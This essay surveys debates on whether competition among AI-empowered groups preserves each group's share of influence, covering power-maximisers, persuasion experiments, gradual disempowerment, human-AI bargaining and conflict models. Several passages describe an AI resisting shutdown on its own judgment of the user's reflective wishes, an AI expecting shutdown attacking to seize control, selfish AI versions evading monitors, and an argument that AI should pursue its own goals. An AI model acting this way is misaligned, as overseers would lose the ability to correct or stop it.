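A power-maximiser wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith called such actors "locusts", but later regretted the name because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose burning a whole galaxy's resources would let an actor travel 1% faster to the next one. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years from ours, so the trip takes about 5 million years at half the speed of light. A ship that is 1% faster arrives almost 50,000 years earlier, which is enough to win the galaxy if the first to arrive keeps it.

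The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would both hate to burn galaxies, because a burned galaxy can't hold happy people or paperclips. Either could copy the power-maximiser and burn every galaxy it reached, but it would then have nothing left to use. If it burned the galaxies on the way and kept the last ones, it could use only those. If it burned nothing, it would keep what it already had but lose the race for the rest. In each case, it would end up with far less to use than an equal share of the original resources.

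Bargaining doesn't help much either. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser can agree not to burn galaxies, since both would gain. A power-maximiser might accept a truce if fighting slowed its growth, but nobody could persuade it to spare a galaxy, because it wants to burn resources. Arms control has the same problem, since a power-maximiser likes having weapons.

How much this matters depends on physics in which Carlsmith claims no expertise. If ordinary ships can already reach 99.99% of the speed of light, no rival could arrive at Andromeda more than about 250 years ahead of them, so burning a galaxy to go faster would gain very little. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that space favours defenders, because an attacker has to send forces a very long way. On that basis, the commenter estimated that leaving power-maximisers entirely alone would lose about 20% of the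 future's expected value. However, an advantage in defending galaxies would not help a group that reaches a galaxy after a rival has.

### More ordinary handicaps

Carlsmith's other cases do not require such unusual rivals. Someone who refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than someone who doesn't. This is a handicap only where those methods work, and a known liar may struggle to find trading partners. Some strategies also cause harm directly, for instance through exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith warned against taking much comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because a century of history covers very few of the possible political systems. Needing to protect fragile human bodies is another handicap, and so is preferring to spend rather than save.

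Value drift is a gradual change in what an actor or its successors care about. An owner who wants future AI systems and heirs to share today's values has to keep checking them, which takes resources. Suppose this lowers the owner's growth rate from 10% a year to 9.9%. Against an equally rich rival who doesn't check, the owner's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 48% after a century and 29% after a thousand years. But the rival's original values don't necessarily win, because the rival's successors may care about something else entirely.

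A lack of reflection can also be an advantage. An actor that never asks whether its plan involves suffering can start sooner than one that stops to find out. The hasty actor may even be pursuing a plan it would have rejected after some thought. The commenter who discussed defence in space feared a race to launch space probes because it would penalise people who wanted to think first.

### Whether an AI should respect its user's mistakes

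Wei Dai raised a related problem in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano had suggested that unaligned AI systems gain a one-time advantage if people care less about the distant future than those systems do. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, if people would later wish they had cared more.

Wei Dai saw this as one example of a general problem. People make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets its user correct or overrule it, may have to go along with those mistakes. For example, a user might insist on keeping a factory that the AI expects to become worthless. An AI that pursued the user's true goals directly would sell the factory. An unaligned rival has no user to obey, and it can also take advantage of other people's errors, so a corrigible AI may be unable to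 keep up.

Christiano answered that the AI should serve the user's preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking carefully. These include wishes to stay in control and to be well informed. He pointed out that users may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so the wish for control can't be only about how things seem to them. The AI's judgments about which resources are valuable would draw on everything unaligned systems know.

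Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using one idea in two ways. Christiano's earlier writing had described AI that serves narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, but here he was describing AI that gathers whatever will be useful in the long run. The second kind sounds competitive, unlike the first, but less obviously safe. Christiano said that the narrow examples were about steps in training, not the finished system.

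Another commenter objected that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that served the reflective user might displease the actual one. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that might resist being switched off because it had concluded that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that corrigibility depends on what the user would want on reflection, but thought it might still be wise to make AI accept correction in every case, as a safeguard. That brings back Wei Dai's original problem, because the AI would also accept correction when its user was wrong. The size of the handicap would then depend on how often users overrule good advice.

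### Goals that are easy to measure

Values can also compete within one person. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagined people making many copies of one AI and giving each copy a different goal. If the AI served some goals better than others, the copies with those goals would gain resources at the expense of the rest. Hubinger was particularly worried about goals that are easy to measure, because current training methods work best for them.

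*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) gives the example of an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to go well. If the AI is much better at making money than at achieving the other two goals, he might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out. Or he might see the danger but feel forced to go ahead because Google's competitors are using similar systems.

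Hubinger's proposed test measures how strongly an AI can push towards each goal. First rank all possible actions by how well they serve the goal. Then find the fraction q such that picking at random from the top q of the ranking would do as well as the AI does. The AI's optimisation power for that goal, in bits, is

optimisation power = −log₂ q

An AI that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits, and one that matches the top millionth has about 20. If an AI had 20 bits for raising profits and 10 for improving the world, the standard deviation across the two goals would be 5 bits. A system suited to strategy-stealing would have a standard deviation close to zero across all the goals people might give it.

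Ranking the actions solves a problem with Hubinger's earlier measure, which compared how much value an AI added for each goal. A commenter pointed out that every AI would look biased towards making paperclips over perpetual motion machines, because no AI can build a perpetual motion machine. Under the newer test, an AI can score well on a hard goal by choosing one of the best actions available, even if that action achieves little. But in practice nobody can rank all possible actions by how much they improve the world, and the worry arose in the first place because such things are hard to judge.

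Another commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That would help someone with no competitors, but Pichai's company would fall behind while it waited, unless its rivals waited too.

### Whether persuasion favours some positions

Carlsmith also suggested that some values may be easier to spread than others. A group can lose influence when its members change their minds, even if nobody loses money, because the former members now spend theirs on something else. A rival group can use the same chatbot to win people over, but it can't use the same message, and one side may have better evidence or an audience that already half agrees with it.

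Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested AI persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points more than in a control group. About 40% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

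Some of the results suggest that rivals can copy the technique. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. But this required training the second model, itself a version of GPT-4o, on more than 56,000 conversations.

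The results on honesty are mixed. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made one version of GPT-4o less accurate, with the share of its claims that were accurate falling from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told a model to make information up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The false claims may therefore have been a by-product of making many claims quickly.

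Hackenburg and colleagues chose a politically balanced set of issues to study model size, training and rhetoric, not to find out which positions are easier to defend. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares the two directions. In its second experiment, 6,157 people discussed either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants in the US. The chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the average change compared with a placebo group, in percentage points.

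| Model | Persuading opponents to support the policy | Persuading supporters to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Every model was roughly twice as effective when arguing for the policy, which in both cases was the more Democratic position. If this gap were permanent, equal access to AI would not keep the two camps equal. Suppose that each year 26.2% of opponents became supporters and 11.8% of supporters became opponents. The camps would stop changing size when the two flows were equal. If S is the fraction who support the policy,

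0.118 S = 0.262 (1 − S), so S ≈ 0.69

Supporters would end up with about 69% of the population, whatever the starting split. The other side's share would shrink but not disappear, whereas it would eventually disappear if that side's wealth always grew more slowly.

Chen and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the gap. The models argued for the policy only with opponents and against it only with supporters, so opponents may simply have been easier to persuade. The gap might also come from the choice of issues or from the kind of people who join online survey panels.

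A later experiment found a gap in the opposite direction. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 registered voters' opinions on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations on average. Arguments against the policy moved its supporters by 0.42, while arguments for it moved its opponents by 0.22.

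Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks. This moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. This time, opponents moved slightly more than supporters. One likely reason is that arguments for a basic income were easier for the chatbot to bring up. It did so in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, against 1.8 for arguments against. The researchers had not planned to compare supporters with opponents, and the differences in the hidden version are tiny. Still, the results suggest that a position's advantage can depend on how people encounter it.

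The clearest test of an asymmetry compares how well AI persuades people of true and false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant, even though about 91% of the theories were false.

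The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6. In this setting, an honesty rule therefore barely weakened the side with the facts and mainly handicapped people whose position depends on falsehoods. Those people have a reason to ignore the rule, and without it the truth had no clear advantage.

Persuasion also depends on who seems to be speaking. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists about a policy. ChatGPT changed minds in both parties, but it was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their side. A group can copy a rival's chatbot more easily than the rival's reputation. Changed opinions can also lead to changed behaviour, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade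 people to take political actions* (2026) found in experiments with petitions.

Taken together, these experiments do not show that either side of politics has a general advantage. They also concern policies and factual beliefs, which people may change without changing their basic values. Someone can stop supporting a basic income and still care just as much about poverty.

### Whether the majority should restrain some values

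Carlsmith admitted that his argument is a little unfair because he chooses the rival. For any set of values, some other possible set will surely beat it. But a rival with bad values might also refuse to lie or have something fragile to protect. Good values could also have advantages, as the truth did when the AI had to be accurate. An audience member suggested that markets already reward whoever gives people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so they help good values only if the people who hold them can pay.

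Power-maximisers may also never exist, since nobody has to build one. Carlsmith finds some hope in this, but he also sees constant pressure towards power-maximising. People and organisations that start to value money or power for its own sake tend to get more of it, so partial power-maximisers could arise without anyone intending it.

If power-maximisers did arise, everyone else might restrain them. Another member of the audience proposed allowing every set of values except theirs. There might be time to act, since a small actor with a slight growth advantage would need centuries to catch up. A majority may be able to stop a rival that it can't copy, though Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee this because the contest isn't symmetric.

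Carlsmith worries about how the majority would do this. It might have to ban the creation of certain kinds of minds, or limit space settlement, population growth and new technology. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce such rules could become totalitarian. It could also be incompetent, and preside over a uniform culture that no longer learns. It would have to keep its own values from drifting for as long as the rules were needed. If it ever met an alien civilisation that had not restrained itself, it would probably lose, though Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are close enough to matter.

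Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Power-maximisers would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that capable would be conscious. He suggests that their world might be like nature today, which some people find wonderful and others horrifying. He tentatively concludes that the best futures need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against power-maximisers, despite the dangers.

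Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. For power-maximisers, the main unknowns are how much extra speed a galaxy's resources could provide and how easily the first to arrive could defend what they found. For persuasion, researchers could repeat Costello and colleagues' design with moral values instead of conspiracy theories, and follow the participants for months. If the same values kept winning across different models and countries, that would count strongly against the strategy-stealing assumption. The disadvantage of moral constraints may be the easiest to measure. Researchers could have copies of one AI trade with each other for a long time, forbid half of them to lie, and see which half ends up richer.

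## The view that a stable share is not control over the outcome

Even if none of these handicaps existed, keeping every group's share of influence constant would not guarantee a good outcome. Every share could stay the same while people's lives got worse and the groups together became less able to choose among overall outcomes.

### Equal shares of a smaller total

Suppose a hundred groups hold 100 units each, so that each has a 1% share. Any group can take an action, such as running a factory that pollutes a shared river, that gains it 2 units but makes every group, including itself, lose 0.05 units. A group that acts is 1.95 units better off than if it hadn't, whatever the others do, so all of them act. Each gains 2 units, loses 100 × 0.05 = 5 units, and ends with 97.

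| Groups that act | Holdings of a group that acts | Holdings of a group that refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 101.95 | 99.95 |
| 40 | 100 | 98 |
| 99 | 97.05 | 95.05 |
| 100 | 97 | – |

Every group still has a 1% share, but each is 3 units worse off. The strategy-stealing assumption holds fully in this example, since any group can copy any other, and the copying causes the damage. A group that refuses to join in while the other 99 act loses both wealth and share, ending with 95.05 units and about 0.98% of the total.

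If all the groups agreed not to act, each would keep its 100 units. A partial agreement could also help its members. If 41 groups refrain and 59 act, the 41 end with 97.05 units each, slightly more than the 97 they would have had without the agreement. But the other 59 end with 99.05 each, and the combined share of the 41 drops from 41% to about 40.5%. If the same choice came up every year, the 41 would keep losing share as long as they kept their agreement. Groups may therefore have to choose between their welfare and their share.

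Collective direction fails in this example because the groups don't reach an available outcome that they all prefer. It can also fail while everyone gets richer. If the action took only 0.01 units from each group, all hundred would act and each would gain 1 unit, but they might still not pursue a joint project that would have given each of them 10.

People have never had full collective control over how society develops. One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment pointed out that even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre, because the law protects the company. The question is whether AI would weaken this already limited control.

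### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think that these systems' dependence on people may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce.

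Governments depend on people to serve as soldiers and police as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers and police may refuse orders, or stand aside during a revolt, if a government mistreats the population they come from. Automated forces would remove that limit on mistreatment. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

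Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence parts of society have on each other can spread harm as easily as prevent it. A healthy government might regulate harmful companies, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help, but it would leave the government more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

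All of this could happen without a plot by AI systems. Companies adopt AI because it is useful, and governments adopt it because their rivals do. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't, and the strongest economies could end up in the states whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that an apparently beneficial technology can reduce human well-being by making unequal states more competitive.

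The evidence for this argument is mainly historical examples. For instance, states that live on oil revenue tend to be more independent of their citizens. Such examples make it plausible that governments treat people better when they need those people, but they don't show how much of today's good treatment would continue if only laws, elections and habit sustained it. Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements that could help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws.

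### Why personal AI might not be enough

Giving everyone an aligned AI would address part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose, as one remedy, AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. But they think society could drift away from what people want even if each AI did exactly what its user asked. In the hundred-group example, a perfectly aligned AI would advise its group to act, because acting is better for the group whatever the others do.

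One of the paper's authors said in a forum discussion that even fully aligned representatives might not solve such problems in people's favour. The author was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether collective agreement becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

The author compared people's situation to that of monkeys living in a large, valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But humans carry out all the important economic activity and decision-making among themselves, and some people, companies and governments care only about their own growth and security. The monkeys' side can't always create wealth as well as independent humans can, so the monkeys become a small group with little power. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest, and the government taxes it heavily. Even monkeys who own index funds,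 which track a whole market, eventually have to sell their land, and then the rent bankrupts them.

The analogy combines a loss of share with a loss of control over the outcome. The monkeys lose share because their side earns less than its rivals, which would not happen if the strategy-stealing assumption held. Greenblatt's reply applies to this loss, since owners whose AI competes as well as anyone's should not lose share. But suppose every monkey had a representative who earned as much as any other human. The monkeys would keep their share of the wealth, but they couldn't stop the city from growing around the forest unless they reached an agreement with everyone who wanted the land.

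Institutions could further weaken people's control by pursuing agendas of their own, which Christiano lists as a possible failure. A charity that starts out helping the poor, for example, might come to judge itself by how much money it raises. A commenter who sorted Christiano's list said that this failure and one of the AI failures both arise because it is easier to build something that pursues a goal people can check. If an institution controls resources and nobody can redirect it, people have lost those resources even if every AI system is aligned with its user. Ownership figures may not show the loss, because people might still own the institution on paper.

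### Competition that agreement could end

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse negative-sum competition with failures of the strategy-stealing assumption. In negative-sum competition, everyone ends up worse off than they would under some available agreement. An arms race is the standard example, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. When the strategy-stealing assumption fails, one side has an advantage it wants to keep, so an agreement may not help.

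Carlsmith considers negative-sum competition the easier problem, because the parties can foresee the losses and make commitments that each can trust. He admits that this is hard in practice, though better technology might help.

One of his examples, a race to settle space, comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson, an economist, wanted to explain why we see no sign of aliens, and modelled how a civilisation might spread between the stars. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", ships that land at a new star system, build a colony and launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them.

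Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were greater than 1 at the front of the wave, colonists there could give up some of that growth in return for speed, for example by launching their seeds sooner, and pull ahead. Eventually some would do so. The front therefore settles at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, where

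N/A = 1

On average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. The colonies at the front produce a great deal, but they use up the gains to stay ahead.

The model also implies that colonists would pay far more for tougher ships. If the risk of destruction is the same for every unit of distance, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. If one plain ship in a trillion would survive the trip, one tougher ship in a million would, so a colony should be willing to pay up to a million times as much for each tougher ship.

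Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but mostly spares the thick trunks. Colonists at the front would ignore resources that can't support fast growth, so a lot of matter might remain unused.

In Carlsmith's version of the race, every party would prefer to go more slowly and waste less. Two equally capable civilisations might each end up with half the stars, as they would have without the race, but they would have burned much of what they could have used.

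That description fits only part of Hanson's model, which is driven by selection. Colonists start with varied values, or their values change over time, and those who care most about staying in front stay there. After many generations, the colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there. They don't regret the waste, so they would gain little from an agreement to slow down. In this way, negative-sum competition can produce actors much like Carlsmith's power-maximisers. The founders could agree to go slowly before the first launch, but the agreement would have to bind distant descendants who might not share their reasons for it.

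The strength of this selection would depend on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so have many generations. If ships travelled much farther before stopping, there would be few generations, and competition among the colonists might lead to different strategies.

### Whether a smaller share makes people worse off

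The researcher Matthew Barnett challenged the idea that humans need to keep their share. In a January 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that this need not harm them because the world is not zero-sum. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution, though individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, used the same history as a warning in his interview with Wiblin, saying that the English aristocracy owned all the land yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

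Barnett had made a related point in April 2024, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He thought the paper's definition of disempowerment was too vague, partly because it did not separate out the case where humans receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living.

If humans' share of the world's income fell from 100% to 1%, they would have as much income as before once the world economy was 100 times larger. That would take about 156 years at 3% annual growth, or 48 years at 10%. If the economy grew a thousandfold, humans would have ten times their original income.

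Barnett was defending only a peaceful and lawful change, in which AI systems with goals of their own would become much richer than humans but could still trade with them. When asked what humans would have to sell, he said they could own land, businesses and investments, and live off them as retirees do today. He expected the law to protect them. Any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but most people don't live in fear that everyone else will rob them.

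He also questioned whether only human welfare matters. AI systems might be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count. If so, he thought they should be free to develop and pursue their own goals peacefully, as human children are.

Another commenter doubted that such laws would bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The commenter also asked what would happen if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than humans, since the AI systems might eventually own all the capital. Barnett's argument doesn't require human and AI returns to be equal, but it does require human income to keep growing, or at least not shrink.

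A falling share is more dangerous when people need something that economic growth can't supply more of, such as land on Earth. If AI systems have 99% of the money and want the land that people need, they can bid up its price until many humans can't afford enough of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one route from relative to absolute disempowerment. Energy and raw materials could become unaffordable in the same way, while entertainment and other products of cheap AI labour stayed plentiful.

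### What bargaining guarantees

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to test the hope that humans and AI will both keep gaining from each other. In that theory, each side can count on only what it would get if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose a farmer has 100 sacks of grain, and a stronger neighbour arrives who could seize half. A peaceful deal that leaves the farmer with 60 sacks is better for the farmer than a fight, but worse than never having met the neighbour.

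In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans receive a fraction x, their welfare is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−s x)

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans can live as well as before on a tenth of them. In general, they need a fraction 1/s.

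An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them resources only if it gets something back. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. Human cooperation is then worth 1 − θ of its output, and it will never give up more than that fraction of the resources. A deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

1/s < 1 − θ

With s = 10, such a deal can exist until the AI can produce 90% of its full output alone. The fraction 1 − θ must also exceed the share humans need to keep supplying their labour and infrastructure. Even when both conditions hold, an AI with strong bargaining power may pay humans only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than before AI.

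Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can harm the AI when talks fail. Suppose they can destroy a fraction γ of its potential output. A deal that leaves humans as well off as before then requires 1/s < 1 − θ + γ. If the AI needs no human help, θ is 1 and the condition becomes 1/s < γ. But a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows. An AI held back only by this threat would also do better without humans, so the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

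After humans lose both kinds of leverage, an AI that wants their resources will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Let α be the weight that it puts on human welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal, and let κ be the amount of its goal that it achieves per unit of resources. For both sides to benefit, the model requires

α > (κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.63)

If κ and s are both 10, α must be above about 61%. If κ rises to 1,000 while s stays at 10, α must be above 99.4%. But if both rise to 1,000, the threshold is still about 61%. Near-perfect alignment is therefore necessary only if the AI's use for resources grows much faster than humans' own, though the exact percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare.

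Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. Growth may make humans very cheap to support, as Barnett's argument suggests. But in the model, an uncaring AI would still have no reason to support them, because it could use whatever they receive. Mohseni also agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have.

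Mohseni also makes the important assumptions that, as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less, gains bargaining power and can do humans more harm, while humans can do it less harm in proportion to its output. The assumption that AI will need humans less would fail if the economy kept creating tasks that only humans could do.

The two sides also disagree about how well the law would protect humans. Mohseni argues that property rights and contracts protect the weaker party only while the stronger party would lose more than it gained by breaking them. If humans had no leverage left, they would need an enforcer that cared about them or an AI built to respect the law. Barnett's comparison with today's individuals is weaker in that case, because today other people of roughly similar power rely on the same laws and have their own reasons to defend them.

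An AI that cares about humans might not last if competing versions of it grow faster. Suppose one version leaves humans 10% of its resources and another leaves them nothing. If each version spreads in proportion to what it keeps, the selfish one takes over unless it loses at least 10% of its resources to penalties on average. If monitors confiscate half of the selfish version's resources whenever they catch it, they must catch it at least 20% of the time to prevent this.

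Most of these results concern AI with goals of its own, whereas the strategy-stealing assumption concerns people whose AI works for them. Mohseni's model can also cover AI that remains a tool. The stronger party is then whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. A group keeps its leverage over the stronger party only if it supplies something that party can't get elsewhere. If several groups offer the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if talks failed.

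A group's bargaining position therefore depends heavily on what it would have without a deal. A group that owns 1% of the world's resources, and has AI good enough to defend and invest them, can refuse a bad offer and keep roughly that 1%. Someone with only labour to sell has no resources to fall back on. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the first group can keep roughly its share even if its rivals don't care what happens to it.

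A stable share doesn't ensure that the groups will reach the agreements they need. In the hundred-group example, each group gets 97 units if there is no deal, and bargaining guarantees no more than that. Mohseni also says a deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it. If one side expects its rival to become much stronger, it may stop a project that could benefit both, because it can't trust the rival to share the gains later. A binding promise would solve this. Mohseni thinks such a promise is most likely to work if the parties make it while the weaker side still has leverage, but it would have to hold against a party that might later outthink whoever enforces it.

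## Whether destructive weapons and threats let a small group gain share

A group's bargaining position depends on what would happen if talks failed, so it can get better terms by making failure worse for everyone else. A destructive enough weapon would let even a very small group do this. Christiano considered a case in which 1% of actors demand an even split of the world's resources and threaten to destroy everything if the others refuse.

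### Why the majority can't copy the threat

Suppose the world holds 100 units of resources, and a group that owns one of them threatens destruction unless the others give up 49 of their 99. If the others are sure that the group would carry out the threat, they can yield and keep 50 units or refuse and keep nothing. If they are unsure and care only about how much they expect to keep, they should refuse only when they put the chance of destruction below about 49.5%, because a 50.5% chance of keeping 99 units is worth about 50 units.

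If the other 99 groups made the same threat, a hundred groups would each be demanding half the world. At most two could get it, and if the rest carried out their threats, nothing would survive. Taylor's theorem excludes this situation by assuming a fixed total, but here the total can fall to zero.

The majority could also act as one group and demand the small group's unit, but it has too much to lose. The small group risks 1 unit for a chance at 50. Even if it is certain to carry out the threat when refused, it gains on average whenever the others have more than a 2% chance of yielding. The majority would be risking 99 units for a chance at 100, so it would need to be more than 99% sure that the small group would yield.

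This calculation assumes that both sides dislike a ruined world equally. A group that doesn't mind a ruined world has even less to lose, so its threat is easier to believe. Christiano called this problem value-sensitive bargaining, because the terms depend on what each side wants as well as on what it owns.

A reckless group can gain share without making any demands. Suppose a hundred groups hold 1 unit each, and a new technology has a 95% chance of doubling the holdings of the group that uses it and a 5% chance of destroying everything. A group that uses it can expect to hold 1.9 units, while the expected holdings of the other 99 groups fall from 99 units to about 94. Groups that care about the survival of civilisation for its own sake may decline the gamble, and if civilisation survives, they lose share to any group that took it. If all hundred groups took the gamble independently, civilisation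 would have about a 0.6% chance of surviving.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects to be shut down, and wants to survive, may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. For either reason, an AI could attack even if it is weaker than humanity as a whole.

Another difference is that an AI system running on well-protected computers might survive a weapon that left people without food or clean air. A human group could build the same weapon, but it would have to pay for shelters, medicines and early warning to protect its own people. Like the cost of supporting citizens, this cost would keep lowering the group's share only if it grew along with the economy, which might happen if attacks kept getting cheaper.

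### How force divides resources

Most conflicts are over resources that the winner wants to keep. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) modelled such conflicts under anarchy, which he defined as a system where participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include states competing for the world's resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. In the model, each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it has and fighting to seize or defend resources.

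Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, a survey of this research, gives the most common formula for the result of a fight. If two sides have G₁ and G₂ weapons, side 1's chance of winning everything is

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

If the sides settle under the threat of war, p₁ can instead be side 1's share. The ratio of the two sides' gains equals the ratio of their forces raised to the power m, so m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the seventeenth century than for medieval feudal levies. The table shows the results when one side has three times as much force as the other.

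| Decisiveness m | Ratio of gains | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 4% |

Unequal sides gain in proportion to their force only if m = 1. Any departure from proportionality compounds if everything is at stake in each round and each side uses its winnings to fund its next army. A side that started with 1% of the total would have about 9% after one round and 24% after two if m were 0.5, but about 0.01% after one round if m were 2.

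This does not contradict the strategy-stealing assumption, which compares groups of similar size. If the same formula covered a hundred equal groups fighting separately, each would get 1% whatever the value of m. But the 99 human groups would do better against the AI as one army when m is above 1, and separately when m is below 1.

### Why the weaker side may arm more heavily

So far we have assumed that the two sides put equal fractions of their resources into fighting, but they may choose different fractions. In Skaperdas's basic model, two countries each divide their resources between weapons and goods, then fight over all the goods. If they are equally good at producing goods, they choose to make the same number of weapons, even if one is much richer, as long as the poorer one has enough resources to make that many.

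Suppose the countries have 70 and 30 units, and m is 0.5. In the model's solution, each country makes about 16.7 units of weapons. That leaves 66.7 units of goods, so each country expects 33.3. The poorer country expects more than the 30 units it could have consumed if property were secure, and the richer one loses more than half of what it had.

*The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) describes the same tendency. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. The richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. Skaperdas also cautions that equal arming depends on the model's simple assumptions. If countries dislike risk, or produce different goods that are worth more together, the one with more resources will usually be more powerful.

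Being good at peaceful work can be a disadvantage, because a productive country gives up more goods for each weapon it makes and so makes fewer. With m = 1, a country four times as productive as its rival would make half as many weapons as the rival and get only a third of the goods. It could copy its rival's military plan exactly, but it would give up more goods than the rival does. Skaperdas compares this to the repeated conquest of rich, settled states by less productive peoples from Central Asia.

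### When anarchy breaks down

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and every contestant has enough income to survive. Otherwise anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, or to disorder in which nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them.

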